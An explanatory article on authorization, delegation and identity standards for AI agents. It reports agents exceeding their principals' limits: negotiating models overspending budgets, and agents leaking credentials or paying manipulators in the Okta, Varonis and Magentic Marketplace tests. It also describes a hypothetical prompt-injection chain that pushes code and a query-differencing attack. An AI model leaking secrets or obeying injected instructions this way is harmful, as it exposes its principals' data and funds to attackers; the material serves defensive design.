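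Surprisingly, if two agents cooperate, rights can move between them in either direction, whichever way the original permission runs. Suppose a reporting agent has *grant* over an archive agent, so it can pass rights to that agent but can't take any from it. The archive agent can read old sales records. The reporting agent creates a new account, over which it has both *take* and *grant*, and gives the archive agent *grant* over the account. The archive agent then passes its right to read the records to the account, and the reporting agent takes that right from the account.

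A company whose agents can create accounts and hand each other credentials should assume that rights can pass in either direction between them. Key-bound tokens may not fit the model, because their holders can't necessarily pass on every right they have.

### What this means for agents that request or create rights

No product can reliably answer the safety question for every system in which agents create other agents and administrators write whatever rules they like. But a company can choose rules simple enough to analyse, and the result doesn't show that any particular company's system is unsafe, or even that its safety is hard to establish. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a paper on permission prompts in coding agents, mentions that Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets a user create a role only if the user already has every permission in it. This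 rule applies attenuation to new roles.

The head of sales can approve anyone's request, so the web agent could always read the sales database if she agreed. A more useful analysis leaves her out of the model and checks whether the agent could still gain access. If it could, someone else can open the database, perhaps the administrator who wanted to help Maya.

*When Answering Is Administering* observes that in coding agents, the power to answer a permission prompt implicitly includes the power to change the rules. A user who clicks "always allow" has changed them, probably without thinking of herself as an administrator. An analysis of who can get what access should count her as an administrator, and someone has to repeat the analysis after each such change.

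Two recent undecidability results concern what an agent will do, whereas Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked what the rules would allow in the worst case. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will always act within a fixed set of permissions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, this second question becomes decidable but is still intractable. Permissions remain useful despite these results, because a database can refuse a query that the agent's token doesn't cover without predicting the agent's behaviour.

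### A leak in which nobody exceeds a grant

Even a perfect answer to the safety question would leave out something that the head of sales cares about. Suppose she has let the reporting agent read yearly totals, and the head of marketing has let the web agent publish pages on the company's website. The reporting agent wants a chart for Maya's review and asks the web agent, which is good at charts, to make one:

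1. The reporting agent reads the totals. The database checks its token and allows the query.
2. It sends the web agent a message that contains the figures and asks for a page with a chart.
3. The web agent publishes the page. The website checks its token and allows this.

Every customer's yearly spending is now on the public internet, even though neither agent exceeded its grant and both chains of delegation obey attenuation. The access matrix shows no leak either, because it records only rights, and the web agent never had the right to read the sales database. It received a copy of the data in an ordinary message.

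Together, the two agents could publish sales figures, though neither head of department had authorized this. Franco and Gershenson make the general point that agents which are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. This is also hard to see in the delegation records, because the current draft by Liu and colleagues covers only single-file chains and leaves cases where several paths meet at one agent to future work.

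One remedy is to make restrictions follow the data. The agent program could label anything derived from the sales database "internal", and the website could reject pages with that label. But once a language model has read the figures, anything it writes might depend on them, so to be safe the program would have to label all of it. The company could not then publish even the number of its customers until somebody with authority removed the label. This is inconvenient, but it returns the decision to the head of sales.

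Another remedy is to limit any joint task to what both grants allow. The head of sales allowed reading but not publishing, so the agents cannot publish. This is simpler, but it also blocks publishing a harmless chart of figures that the company has already released. *When Answering Is Administering* cites a system called ChainCaps, which narrows permissions along a sequence of tool calls to prevent cases where each call passes its own check but the sequence is unsafe.

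### The confused deputy

The same kind of combination can occur inside a single program. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write statistics to a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output. When one user gave it the name of the billing file, the compiler wrote its output there and destroyed the records.

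The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler had permission from the company and used it to carry out the user's instructions. Hardy's solution was to have the user supply a *capability*, a credential that both identifies a resource and gives the right to use it. The compiler would then try to open the output file with the user's permission rather than its own, and the request would fail.

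The reporting agent would be in the compiler's position if it used the token it got for Maya's review to answer a colleague from marketing. The agent program can prevent this by keeping separate credentials for each user's session. It can't so easily protect against hidden instructions in a document that Maya asks the agent to read. Those instructions arrive in Maya's own session, where her token is available, and the program can't reliably tell which text led the model to make a given call. Giving the token narrow permissions still limits the damage the instructions can do.

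### Delegation as a graph

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose to keep delegation in a live graph that a server consults at every access, and to use tokens mainly to bring facts into that graph. The approach builds on relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from facts such as "Maya belongs to the analytics team". Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, an open-source system of this kind, and add these relations to a company's existing rules:

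| Relation | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| delegatee | This agent may act for this user or agent, perhaps under conditions such as an expiry time |
| can_execute_on_my_behalf | All the agents that a series of delegatee links connects to this user |
| actor | This session, a live run of an agent, belongs to this agent |
| holder | This session is active in this part of the organisation |
| in_scope | This folder belongs to this part of the organisation |

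The paper confusingly uses "scope" to mean a part of the organisation, such as a department or project. An agent may view a folder if it has both a chain of delegation leading back to a human who may view the folder and a live session in the folder's scope or in a larger scope that contains it.

Ibrahim and Li prove that adding these relations doesn't change any human's permissions. They also prove that whenever the system allows an agent some access, a human has that access, a valid chain runs from that human to the agent, and a suitable session is live. The proofs require the existing rules to meet certain conditions, for instance that every chain starts from a human with the permission in question. In practice, the guarantee also depends on the server checking every access attempt.

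This guarantee is useful but limited, because it requires only that *some* human has the access. Suppose Maya and the head of sales both use the reporting agent, and it has a session open in the sales department for the head of sales. The relations don't link a session to the user it serves, so the agent would also pass the check for the sales database while working for Maya. It would then be a confused deputy, even though all the theorem's conditions hold. Giving the agent a separate identity for each user would avoid this.

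The basic relations don't enforce attenuation between agents either. A helper's access depends on its own sessions and on the human at the start of the chain, so a helper with a session in another department could reach folders that the agent above it can't. Conditions on the delegatee links could prevent this, but only if someone writes them. Ibrahim and Li say that the ordering of permissions varies by field, and they leave formalizing attenuation to future work.

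Their experiments measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users. Each test ran 1,000 operations on an ordinary laptop processor. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than without the agent relations. The average check took 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks must have slowed down much more. Adding a delegation and its session typically took less than 10 milliseconds. Delay is therefore unlikely to be the main objection to the system, although the artificial chains had at most two handovers between agents.

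The paper describes a hypothetical attack but doesn't test the system against any. A planning agent has a reading agent and a coding agent under it, and the reading agent opens a document with a hidden instruction to push the company's code into live use. The reading agent has permission only to read, so the system blocks it from pushing code. However, the planning agent may delegate a code change whenever the task requires one. If the reading agent reports that the document calls for an urgent change, and the planning agent believes it, the coding agent will push the code with a valid chain of delegation leading back to a human who never asked for the change.

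## Bargaining for access with other agents

The sales department's agent can already read the sales database, so Maya's agent could ask it for the figures. The two agents would have to agree on what Maya's agent gets, and each would need some reason to believe what the other claims about itself. Computer scientists studied a strict version of this problem long before language models. Their solution is a useful baseline because the programs in it could not be persuaded to do anything.

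### Showing credentials in turn

*Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) deals with programs that have had no previous contact and hold credentials they shouldn't show to just anyone. A credential is a signed statement about its owner, such as a bank's statement that a firm has $10,000 of credit. Each credential has a release policy, which lists what the other side must show before seeing it. The data or service the client wants has the same kind of policy.

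Suppose the sales department runs its own computer systems, and the two agents have had no contact before. Their principals have set these policies:

| Held by | Item | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting agent | Company badge | Anyone |
| Reporting agent | Maya's signed task | Agents with a sales badge |
| Reporting agent | Proof of its spending limit | Agents with a sales badge |
| Sales agent | Sales badge | Agents with a company badge |
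| Sales agent | List of the regions it covers | Agents with a company badge |
| Sales agent | Yearly totals per customer | Agents with a signed task |

Under the *eager* strategy, each agent sends every credential that the other's last message has unlocked:

1. The reporting agent asks for the totals and sends its company badge.
2. The sales agent sends its sales badge and its list of regions.
3. The reporting agent sends Maya's signed task and proof of its spending limit.
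4. The sales agent sends the totals.

This is quick, but it reveals the reporting agent's spending limit to the sales agent. The limit is irrelevant to the totals, and knowing it could give the sales agent an advantage if the two later discuss a price.

Under the *parsimonious* strategy, the agents begin by exchanging only requests, and work backwards from the goal:

1. The reporting agent asks for the totals.
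2. The sales agent asks for a signed task.
3. The reporting agent asks for a sales badge.
4. The sales agent asks for a company badge.
5. The reporting agent may show its company badge to anyone, so it sends the badge and asks again for a sales badge.
6. The sales agent sends its sales badge.
7. The reporting agent sends the signed task and asks again for the totals.
8. The sales agent sends the totals.

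By step 5, one agent can meet the latest request with something it shows to anyone. Winsborough and colleagues call this the point of confidence, and they prove that any negotiation that reaches it can be completed. If the agents never reach it, they disclose no credentials. Both strategies succeed whenever the policies allow a successful exchange.

The parsimonious strategy kept the spending limit private, but its requests can reveal which credentials an agent holds. When the reporting agent answers "show me a signed task" with "show me a sales badge", it more or less admits that it has a signed task. To hide this, it would have to behave as if it had none. *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006) objects that negotiation has little value if the parties have to mislead each other, because many negotiations would then fail needlessly. The eager strategy avoids this problem, because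 an agent that doesn't receive a credential can't tell whether the other side lacks it or is still waiting for the credential's policy to be met.

The parsimonious strategy also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible disclosure overall. Each agent sends only what the current request needs, but it can't control which of several sufficient credentials the other agent chooses, and an unlucky choice can force it to reveal more later. *PRUNES* (2000) describes another strategy that discloses no irrelevant credentials, though in the worst case the communication it needs grows with the square of the number of credentials. Jiangtao Li et al. point out that in the traditional schemes, an agent can only send a credential whole. If Maya's signed task also mentions that the company may drop some of its customers, the sales agent will read that too.

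### When each waits for the other

Suppose the sales department tightens one policy, so that its agent shows its sales badge only to agents that show it a signed task. The reporting agent won't show its task until it sees the badge, so neither will go first.

An eager negotiation stops after the sales agent sends its list of regions, because the list unlocks nothing. The agents have disclosed a badge and a list for no benefit. In a parsimonious negotiation, they would ask each other for the same two items forever, so Winsborough and colleagues derive a limit. If a client with n credentials hasn't reached the point of confidence within 2(n + 1) requests, it never will. The reporting agent has three credentials, so it can give up after eight requests.

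No exchange satisfies both policies, so the agents would deadlock whatever strategies they used. Somebody has to change one of the policies, for example by letting the reporting agent show its task to any agent with a company badge. The agents can't do this by agreement, because neither of them set the policies.

Language-model agents might well get past the deadlock anyway. The reporting agent could write, "I'm preparing a customer review for Maya, due tomorrow", and the sales agent might believe it. The work would get done, but the reporting agent would have disclosed the task against its policy, and the sales agent would have accepted a claim instead of a signature.

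### Offers, trades, payment and urgency

The older programs could only send credentials or ask for them, so the reporting agent would have either received the yearly totals or not. A language model can propose terms that nobody listed in advance. If the sales agent refuses to release individual orders, Maya's agent can offer to accept totals instead and promise to delete them on Wednesday. The two departments can then reach a deal that suits both, where a fixed set of options would have led to a refusal.

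The sales agent may also ask for something in return, such as the customer complaints that Maya's agent can read, or a payment from the analytics budget. Or Maya's agent may say its request is urgent. A tester swayed Vuppala's assistant just by mentioning a deadline, and another agent could mention one too.

Bargaining lets agents choose terms within what their principals have already allowed, but it can't create authority. If the head of sales's agent negotiates with the company's reporting agent, a legitimate deal must be one that the head of sales allows her agent to make and the company allows the reporting agent to make. The agents may find such a deal that neither principal had thought of. Trust negotiation has this limit built in, because the programs release only what a policy has unlocked.

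The same is true of trades and payments. The reporting agent may read the complaints for its review, but that permission doesn't allow it to trade them for sales figures, however valuable those are. If the head of sales hasn't allowed her agent to release individual orders, an offer of $50 doesn't authorize the release. She can allow her agent to release orders to any department that pays $50, but the authority then comes from her rule, and the payment only meets its condition. She could also write a rule for emergencies, but she would need to say who can declare one, since otherwise any agent could qualify by writing "urgent".

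Human agents sometimes bind their principals beyond their instructions. If a company gives someone the title of sales manager and lets him sign contracts, a customer may be able to enforce a contract that the company had privately told him not to sign. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It depends on what the company led the customer to believe, and the manager can't normally create it through his own claims. The same reasoning suggests that a principal should be careful about how she presents her AI agent to others, but it doesn't show that two agents can create authority between themselves.

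Vague instructions are a more serious difficulty. If the head of sales has told her agent to "help other departments within reason", the agent has to decide what is reasonable when a request arrives at seven in the evening. Maya's agent can argue that individual orders are reasonable, and if it succeeds, the record will show a deal within the sales agent's instructions. The claim about authority is still true, but it gives the head of sales little protection, because the agent under pressure also decides where her limits lie.

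Precise limits can also fail if they apply to each deal separately. Suppose the sales agent may release spending totals only for groups of at least ten customers. Maya's agent asks for the northern region's total, which is $4.2 million, and then for the same total without one particular customer, which is $3.9 million. It can then work out that this customer spent $300,000, even though both answers followed the rule. To prevent this, the sales agent's system would have to record what it releases and check each new answer against that record, which gets hard when several agents ask and may share the answers.

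### What current protocols support

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. If a reporting agent asks a sales agent for individual orders, and the sales agent needs the head of sales's approval to release them, the sales agent can mark the task "authorization required" and explain what is missing. The reporting agent then has to obtain the authorization. If it is itself working on a task for another agent, it can pause that task in the same way, so the request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches a person.

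A2A specifies much less about what happens after someone answers the request. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, says the specification leaves the scope, format, lifetime and revocation of the resulting permission to implementers. Under the working draft, agents may not treat the pause itself as permission. They also may not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for this.

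An A2A message also has no field that names the operation the sender wants. The sales agent has to infer it from ordinary text, so a conventional policy checker has nothing definite to compare with its rules. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation and the data involved. The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, since otherwise an agent could gain access just by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

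The authorization signal is in use. A2A had it before version 1.0 of March 2026, although AGNTCY presents it as new in that version. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* documents a commercial gateway that supports it for version 0.3.0. When a request lacks a second token, the gateway returns the signal with details of where to get one. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* comes closer to trust negotiation by letting the agent doing the work ask for particular signed credentials partway through a task. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that agents using OAuth or API keys can't easily prove qualifications issued by independent organisations. The extension covers the sales agent's requests, but Maya's agent would still need its own release policies to decide which credentials to show.

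In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026), the agents don't bargain over access at all. The organisations that run them, which the draft calls providers, do it beforehand through the Delegation and Authorization Protocol:

1. The two providers prove their identities to each other and set up an encrypted channel.
2. They exchange proposals and counterproposals about the task, the permitted actions, spending limits, time limits and records for audit.
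3. They both sign a *capability*, a token that names the two providers, the two agents and the agreed terms.
4. They encrypt it so that only the agent providing the service can read it, and the client's provider passes it to the client agent.

The client agent then presents the capability and proves that it holds the private key belonging to the identity named inside, so a thief can't use a stolen capability without that key. The design fits the claim about authority well, because the parties that negotiate are answerable for the agents. But Duda and colleagues list the stages of the negotiation without explaining how a provider should decide what to accept. If a provider gives that job to a language model, the other side can try to persuade the model. Because the capability is encrypted, Maya's agent also couldn't read the permission it carried, so its provider would have to tell it the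 terms separately. The proposal is an individual draft at version 00, from June 2026.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on who may contact an agent. Users register their agents with a central service called the Provider and write a contact policy for each. A rule might allow any calendar agent from one company to make contact, with a budget of ten one-time keys. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. To make contact, an agent gets a one-time key from the Provider, and the two agents use it to derive a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues a token that only the other agent can use, with an expiry time and a request limit. When the token runs out, the agent needs another key. With ten keys and a limit of ten requests per token, Maya's agent could make at most 100 requests before the head of sales had to extend its budget, and she could block it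 sooner.

Syros and colleagues estimate the delay for m requests, with at most Q requests per token, as:

delay = (round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × ⌈m/Q⌉

The number of round trips is the number of requests divided by Q, rounded up. The cryptographic work took about 7 milliseconds, so the round trips account for most of the delay. For 100 requests, raising Q from 1 to 10 cuts the number of trips from 100 to 10, but it also lets a compromised agent make more requests before anyone can cut it off. In three test tasks, with the two agents and the Provider on different continents and Q set to 10, the system added 0.165 seconds to each task. The shortest task, an expense report, took about 28 seconds, so the delay was under 0.6% of the running time in all three.

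They also tried eight attacks. The system blocked seven, including attempts to use another agent's token and to make contact without permission. The eighth used a valid token, and the system could only limit how long the attack lasted. This case matters most for bargaining because, even if a contact policy keeps strangers away from the sales agent, Maya's agent can spend all its requests arguing for individual orders once it has a valid token. An attacker may also persuade a user to add a malicious agent to her policy. The design assumes that the Provider follows the rules. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) examines attacks by participants that don't.

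The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar limits to purchases. In its original design, the seller signs the exact goods and price, and a user who is present then approves them in a *cart mandate*. A user who expects to be away signs an *intent mandate* beforehand, stating what the agent may buy and on what conditions. Someone who controls the budget at Maya's company could sign one for a report on customer spending that costs at most $50. The agent could then bargain a seller down from $60 to $45 without asking anyone for approval. But the mandate wouldn't stop the agent from paying $50 for a report that the seller would have sold for $20. Such overpayment is quite likely if the agent reveals its limit.

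| System | What people can settle beforehand | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A authorization signal | Whatever the implementer chooses | Released, with support in commercial products |
| AP2 mandates | Goods, price limits and conditions | Published specification with sample code |
| SAGA | Who may make contact, and how often | Research prototype |
| Delegation and Authorization Protocol | Agents, actions, budgets and time limits | Individual draft |

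### Talking an agent out of its secrets

Some of the best-known evidence that people can manipulate agents into giving up access comes from Okta, which sells identity software. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, running on several language models. The post also advertises Okta's product for managing agents. According to SC Media, the tests lasted several months. Kirk told IT Brew that the team had "just started playing around with OpenClaw". The post doesn't give the number of trials or any success rates, so its results are a set of examples and can't show how often such attacks work.

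In one example, the testers asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The agent put all its stored credentials, including passwords and an API key, in the email address field. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model built without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about how the models most companies use would behave.

In the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled her agent. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an access token but not to show it in the chat, because that would be insecure. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a window on the user's computer. The attacker then reset the agent, erasing its memory of the first request, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one that showed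 the token. Neither request looked especially dangerous alone, and after the reset the agent could no longer connect them.

In another test, an agent handed over a token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Kirk and Daly also saw refusals, particularly from Claude models after repeated attempts. One agent became so suspicious that it wouldn't answer harmless questions about how it stored tokens.

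These tests are of limited relevance to bargaining between agents. The attacker in the Telegram test used the owner's account, and the agent is meant to obey its owner. An experiment by Varonis, another security vendor, is closer to the sales agent's situation because the requests came by email. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* reports that Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent an inbox of invented business data and sent it phishing messages. In one scenario, the agent forwarded cloud-service keys and database login details to an outside Gmail address. The keys were fake, but the agent had no authority to send them to anyone.

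Most controlled studies of agents negotiating with each other have been about money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models bargain as buyers and sellers. Some models consistently got better deals than others, and buyers sometimes overspent their budgets. A budget in a model's instructions is the same kind of limit as an instruction to release only yearly totals of some data, so the overspending is some evidence that a negotiating model shouldn't be the only thing enforcing its principal's limits.

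Microsoft researchers tested manipulation more directly in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace (2025), where businesses' agents tried to win over customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and hidden instructions. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks, while hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send their payments to the manipulative businesses. Newer models may do better, and an agent that can be tricked into choosing a bad restaurant wouldn't necessarily release customer records. The variation still matters to the head of sales, because she can't choose which model the other party's agent uses, and her own agent's resistance may change whenever its developer updates the model.

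She can let the model bargain without giving it the final decision. The sales agent would negotiate terms and write up a proposed deal, and an ordinary program would check it against her limits before the authorization server issued a token. The program would refuse a deal for individual orders, however persuasive Maya's agent was.

The check wouldn't help if the sales agent could read individual orders, because it could copy them into a message without any token. Kirk and Daly point out that an agent can't expose a secret it never had. The agent that negotiates with other departments should therefore be able to read only the data that the head of sales is willing to release. Her own staff need an agent that can look up individual orders, so she would have to run two agents and keep the one with access to orders from answering messages from outside the department.

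## What existing identity standards lack

If the head of sales runs two agents and lets only one of them read individual orders, the sales database has to tell them apart. Existing standards distinguish well between programs that run on one company's machines. They work less well when an agent changes overnight, works for several people at once, contacts another company or uses a website in a person's name.

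### How a program proves what it is

A *workload identity* lets a running program prove which program it is without anyone logging in. One common standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, and a companion program called SPIRE issues the credentials. For the reporting agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule that a program started from a certain file, under a certain system account, on the company's own servers, has the name "spiffe://company.example/reporting-agent".
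2. When the agent starts, it asks a small SPIRE program on the same machine for its identity. It doesn't need a password or key to ask.
3. The SPIRE program finds out from the operating system which program is asking, and compares the answer with the rules.
4. If a rule matches, SPIRE gives the agent a private key and a certificate containing its name. It replaces both automatically before they expire, typically within an hour.
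5. The agent shows the certificate to the sales database and proves that it holds the private key. The database checks the certificate against the company's public keys.

With SPIFFE, there is no long-lived key to leave in an old script, and a different program that requested an identity from SPIRE would receive either its own identity or none.

The database now has confirmation that a program matching the administrator's rule is running on a machine the company controls. It has no information about which language model the program uses, what instructions it is following or whom it is working for. Kalyanasundaram says in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper from the identity-software company WSO2, that workload identity alone is better for identifying a service than for establishing on whose behalf it is acting.

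WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), the Internet Engineering Task Force group that adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, extends workload identity to requests that pass through many systems. A program can send one token that identifies it and another, signed with its private key, to prove that it isn't using a stolen copy of the first. Kalyanasundaram would combine these with transaction tokens, which carry the names of the user and the agent from one service to the next. Together, the tokens would show the database that the reporting agent is making the request on Maya's behalf, but not whether it is the agent that the head of sales approved.

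### The same name for a different agent

Suppose the head of sales approves the reporting agent's access on Monday evening. At midnight, the vendor replaces the model behind the agent, and somebody at the company rewrites the agent's standing instructions to make it more thorough. The agent's name, certificate and access token still work. SPIRE can check whether the program's file has changed, but the model probably runs on the vendor's servers and the instructions may be in a separate settings file. OAuth still treats the agent as the same client. That is right in one sense, because the same company is responsible for it, but the head of sales approved an agent that behaved differently.

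Running several copies of an agent causes the opposite problem. If the company runs five copies to keep up with demand, SPIFFE will normally give them all the same name. This makes sense for a web server, whose copies are interchangeable. But if one copy of the agent reads a document with hidden instructions and starts collecting customer records, the log will show only "reporting-agent", and blocking that name will stop all five. The company could give each copy its own name, since SPIFFE lets it choose the last part of the name, but no common rule defines when a copy counts as a new agent.

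*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for when an agent keeps its identity and when it gets a new one. A long-lived agent keeps its identity through restarts as long as its "core attributes and memory persist". A copy gets a new identity that records which agent it came from. Each run of a short-lived agent gets its own identity, even if the run lasts only a few seconds.

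They would also include a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the identity. This would detect the new model at midnight but not the new instructions, which can change an agent's behaviour just as much. A company that rents its model never sees the parameters, so it can't compute the hash itself and would have to trust the vendor. The term "core attributes" is also vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent with a new model and its old memory is the same agent.

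There probably isn't one right way to define an agent's identity, because people need it for different purposes. Finding out who is responsible for an agent requires an identity that survives updates, while finding out which copy read the malicious document requires one that lasts for a single run. The head of sales wants to know whether the agent has changed in a way that would have affected her decision. A sensible scheme might therefore give the agent a lasting name, number each run, record the model and instructions, and list in each grant the changes that would end it. She could require a new approval if the model changes but not if somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. Existing standards allow much of this. South, for example, describes adding the model, provider and version to an ordinary workload's identity token.

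### A permission without a purpose

Suppose the reporting agent finishes Maya's review, then uses its token for the sales totals to rank the company's sales staff by how much their customers spend. The database allows the query because the token is valid and its scope covers using the totals for any purpose. The head of sales would object because she approved only a customer review. Mission proposals such as AAuth at least record what she approved, but somebody still has to judge whether a request fits that approval.

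Microsoft has called for OAuth scopes that can pick out particular resources, such as last week's photos, the files in a tax folder, or all emails from addresses at one company. These scopes would help with agents that can reach too much data, but not here, because ranking the staff requires the same totals as the review.

Huang and colleagues propose including a machine-readable statement of an agent's intended tasks in its identity. In their worked example, the statement is "Perform financial risk analysis based on sales and market data." The sample policy checks the agent's role, certified abilities, compliance certificate, database tool and requested table, but not this statement. An agent that passed those checks could therefore use the table for something else. It's hard to see what check could prevent this, because the query would be identical for either purpose.

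Another of their examples is easier to solve. An agent with permission to update stock levels tries to set every item to zero, and the access system allows it. The warehouse software could reject unusually large changes without any information about the agent's purpose. A rule like this works when the request itself looks wrong, but if the harm comes from what the agent does with the data afterwards, the database can't detect it in the query, whichever identity standard it uses.

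### One agent, several users

Suppose the reporting agent works in a chat channel that includes the head of sales, an outside contractor and Maya. The head of sales asks how much the largest customer spent last year. The agent looks up the figure with a token that represents her, and the database correctly allows this. Then the agent posts the answer in the channel, where the contractor reads it.

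South says that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group. OAuth can establish what one user may read, but the company has to choose a rule for combining the rights of three:

| Whose rights the agent uses | What happens | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those of whoever asks | The agent answers the head of sales | The contractor reads the answer |
| Everyone's combined | The agent answers anyone in the channel | The contractor can ask for anything the head of sales may see |
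| Only those that everyone shares | The agent refuses | Adding one contractor can make the agent nearly useless |

South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output, which favours the last rule. That rule is the safest of the three, but it has to cover the agent's memory as well as its queries. If the agent looked up the figure before the contractor joined, it can repeat the figure later without querying the database again. Sending the answer privately to the head of sales would be better still, but the agent program would have to control who sees each message, which OAuth doesn't cover.

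Conflicting instructions are harder. If Maya tells the agent to send the review out at noon and the head of sales tells it to wait, comparing what they may read doesn't determine whom the agent should obey. Huang and colleagues are right that OAuth works poorly when an agent acts for several principals, but a credential that listed all of them would have the same problem, because it would identify Maya and the head of sales without ranking them. The company has to decide whose instruction takes priority, as it does for an employee with two managers.

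### A certificate from an unknown company

When the reporting agent shows its SPIFFE certificate to the outside data service, the service can't tell whether the certificate is genuine, because it has no reason to trust the key that signed it. The two companies can fix this by exchanging public keys in advance, which SPIFFE calls federation. The service can then verify the agent's name, but it still has to trust the agent's company about what is running on that company's machines. South points out that SPIFFE relies on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, and the data service doesn't know or control the infrastructure the agent runs on.

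Advance arrangements also become unmanageable as the number of companies grows. If 100 companies all want to deal with one another, they need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 of them. Kalyanasundaram therefore proposes a different method between companies, which uses *decentralised identifiers* (DIDs) and *verifiable credentials*. Anyone can look up a DID to find a public key, without a prior relationship with its owner. A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims that its holder can show to anyone:

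1. Maya's company signs a credential that states who owns the agent, who is responsible for it, what it may do and when the credential expires.
2. The agent keeps the credential in a digital wallet.
3. It shows the data service only the claims the service needs. It could prove that it works for the company without revealing everything else it may do.
4. The service finds the company's public key through its DID, checks the signature, and checks that the company is on a list of issuers it accepts.

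The service doesn't have to contact the company while it does this. The technology also has institutional backing. Kalyanasundaram notes that the World Wide Web Consortium approved version 2.0 of the credential format in May 2025, and that EU countries must offer their citizens wallets for such credentials.

Trust in a credential comes mostly from the list of issuers. A fraudster can create a DID for an invented company and sign a valid credential with it, so somebody has to decide which companies belong on the list and when to remove them. Huang and colleagues expect the issuers to be mostly government agencies and large technology companies, which makes the system less decentralised than its name suggests.

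Withdrawing a credential promptly is also difficult. If the company discovers at 8 p.m. that someone has hijacked its agent, it can publish a notice that the credential is no longer valid, but a service that checks for notices hourly might keep serving the agent until 9 p.m. Checking before every request is safer, but the service then depends on the notices always being available, much as it would have depended on a central login provider. Kalyanasundaram lists prompt revocation among the open problems.

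### An agent in Maya's browser

Maya is logged in to the company's billing website. If an agent controls her browser, the website receives her session cookie and treats every click as hers. The company may have limited the agent's token to reading customer names, but the agent doesn't use that token in the browser, so it can issue refunds if Maya can. OAuth doesn't cover this case because the agent never asks an authorization server for access.

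The Internet Engineering Task Force has been working since 2025 on Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to identify themselves to websites. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key. The agent signs its web requests with the matching private key and includes the address where the website can find the public one. This is a clear improvement on how bots have mostly identified themselves until now, which is with a line of text that anyone can copy.

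The signature shows who operates the agent. The billing website might learn that a request came from a particular vendor's agent, but not that the agent was working for Maya or that it was supposed to read only names. The method also depends on agents choosing to sign. Software that controls the browser on Maya's own laptop sends ordinary browser requests, and a vendor has little reason to sign if websites respond by blocking its agent. South worries that websites will block automated visitors in general unless they can reliably authenticate them.

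NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if she has given the agent her password. FIDO, the standards body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators, tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Any new method also has to be at least as easy as handing over a password, or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents.

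### Whether to extend the standards or replace them

Kasselman and colleagues, South, and Kalyanasundaram all propose extending existing standards. In Kalyanasundaram's version, OAuth handles permissions, OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) handles identity, and SCIM handles administration. Companies already use SCIM to open and close employees' accounts across many systems. South describes a draft that would add agents to SCIM, each with its own owner and group memberships, so that a company could remove a retired agent from every system with one deletion. Kalyanasundaram would accept a new mechanism only when no existing one can meet the need.

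Microsoft wants agents to be a new kind of principal. They would register as agents instead of clients, hold their own permissions, and show whether they were acting for a user, themselves or another agent. But Microsoft describes these changes as targeted updates to OAuth, so its proposal is closer to extending existing standards than its term "first-class actors" suggests.

Huang and colleagues disagree more deeply with those who would extend current standards, saying that "merely adapting existing protocols is insufficient". They propose a new layer built on decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials, with a directory for finding agents by capability and a system for ending all of an agent's sessions at once.

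One criticism of OAuth is that its permissions are too coarse. In one example, the agents in a disaster-response system end up with scopes like "manage_all_resources". That is a fair description of how people often use OAuth, but Rich Authorization Requests already allows much more detailed permissions. A stronger criticism is that OAuth doesn't handle long chains of agents well, since Token Exchange can record a chain but doesn't let a database consider the earlier agents when it decides on access.

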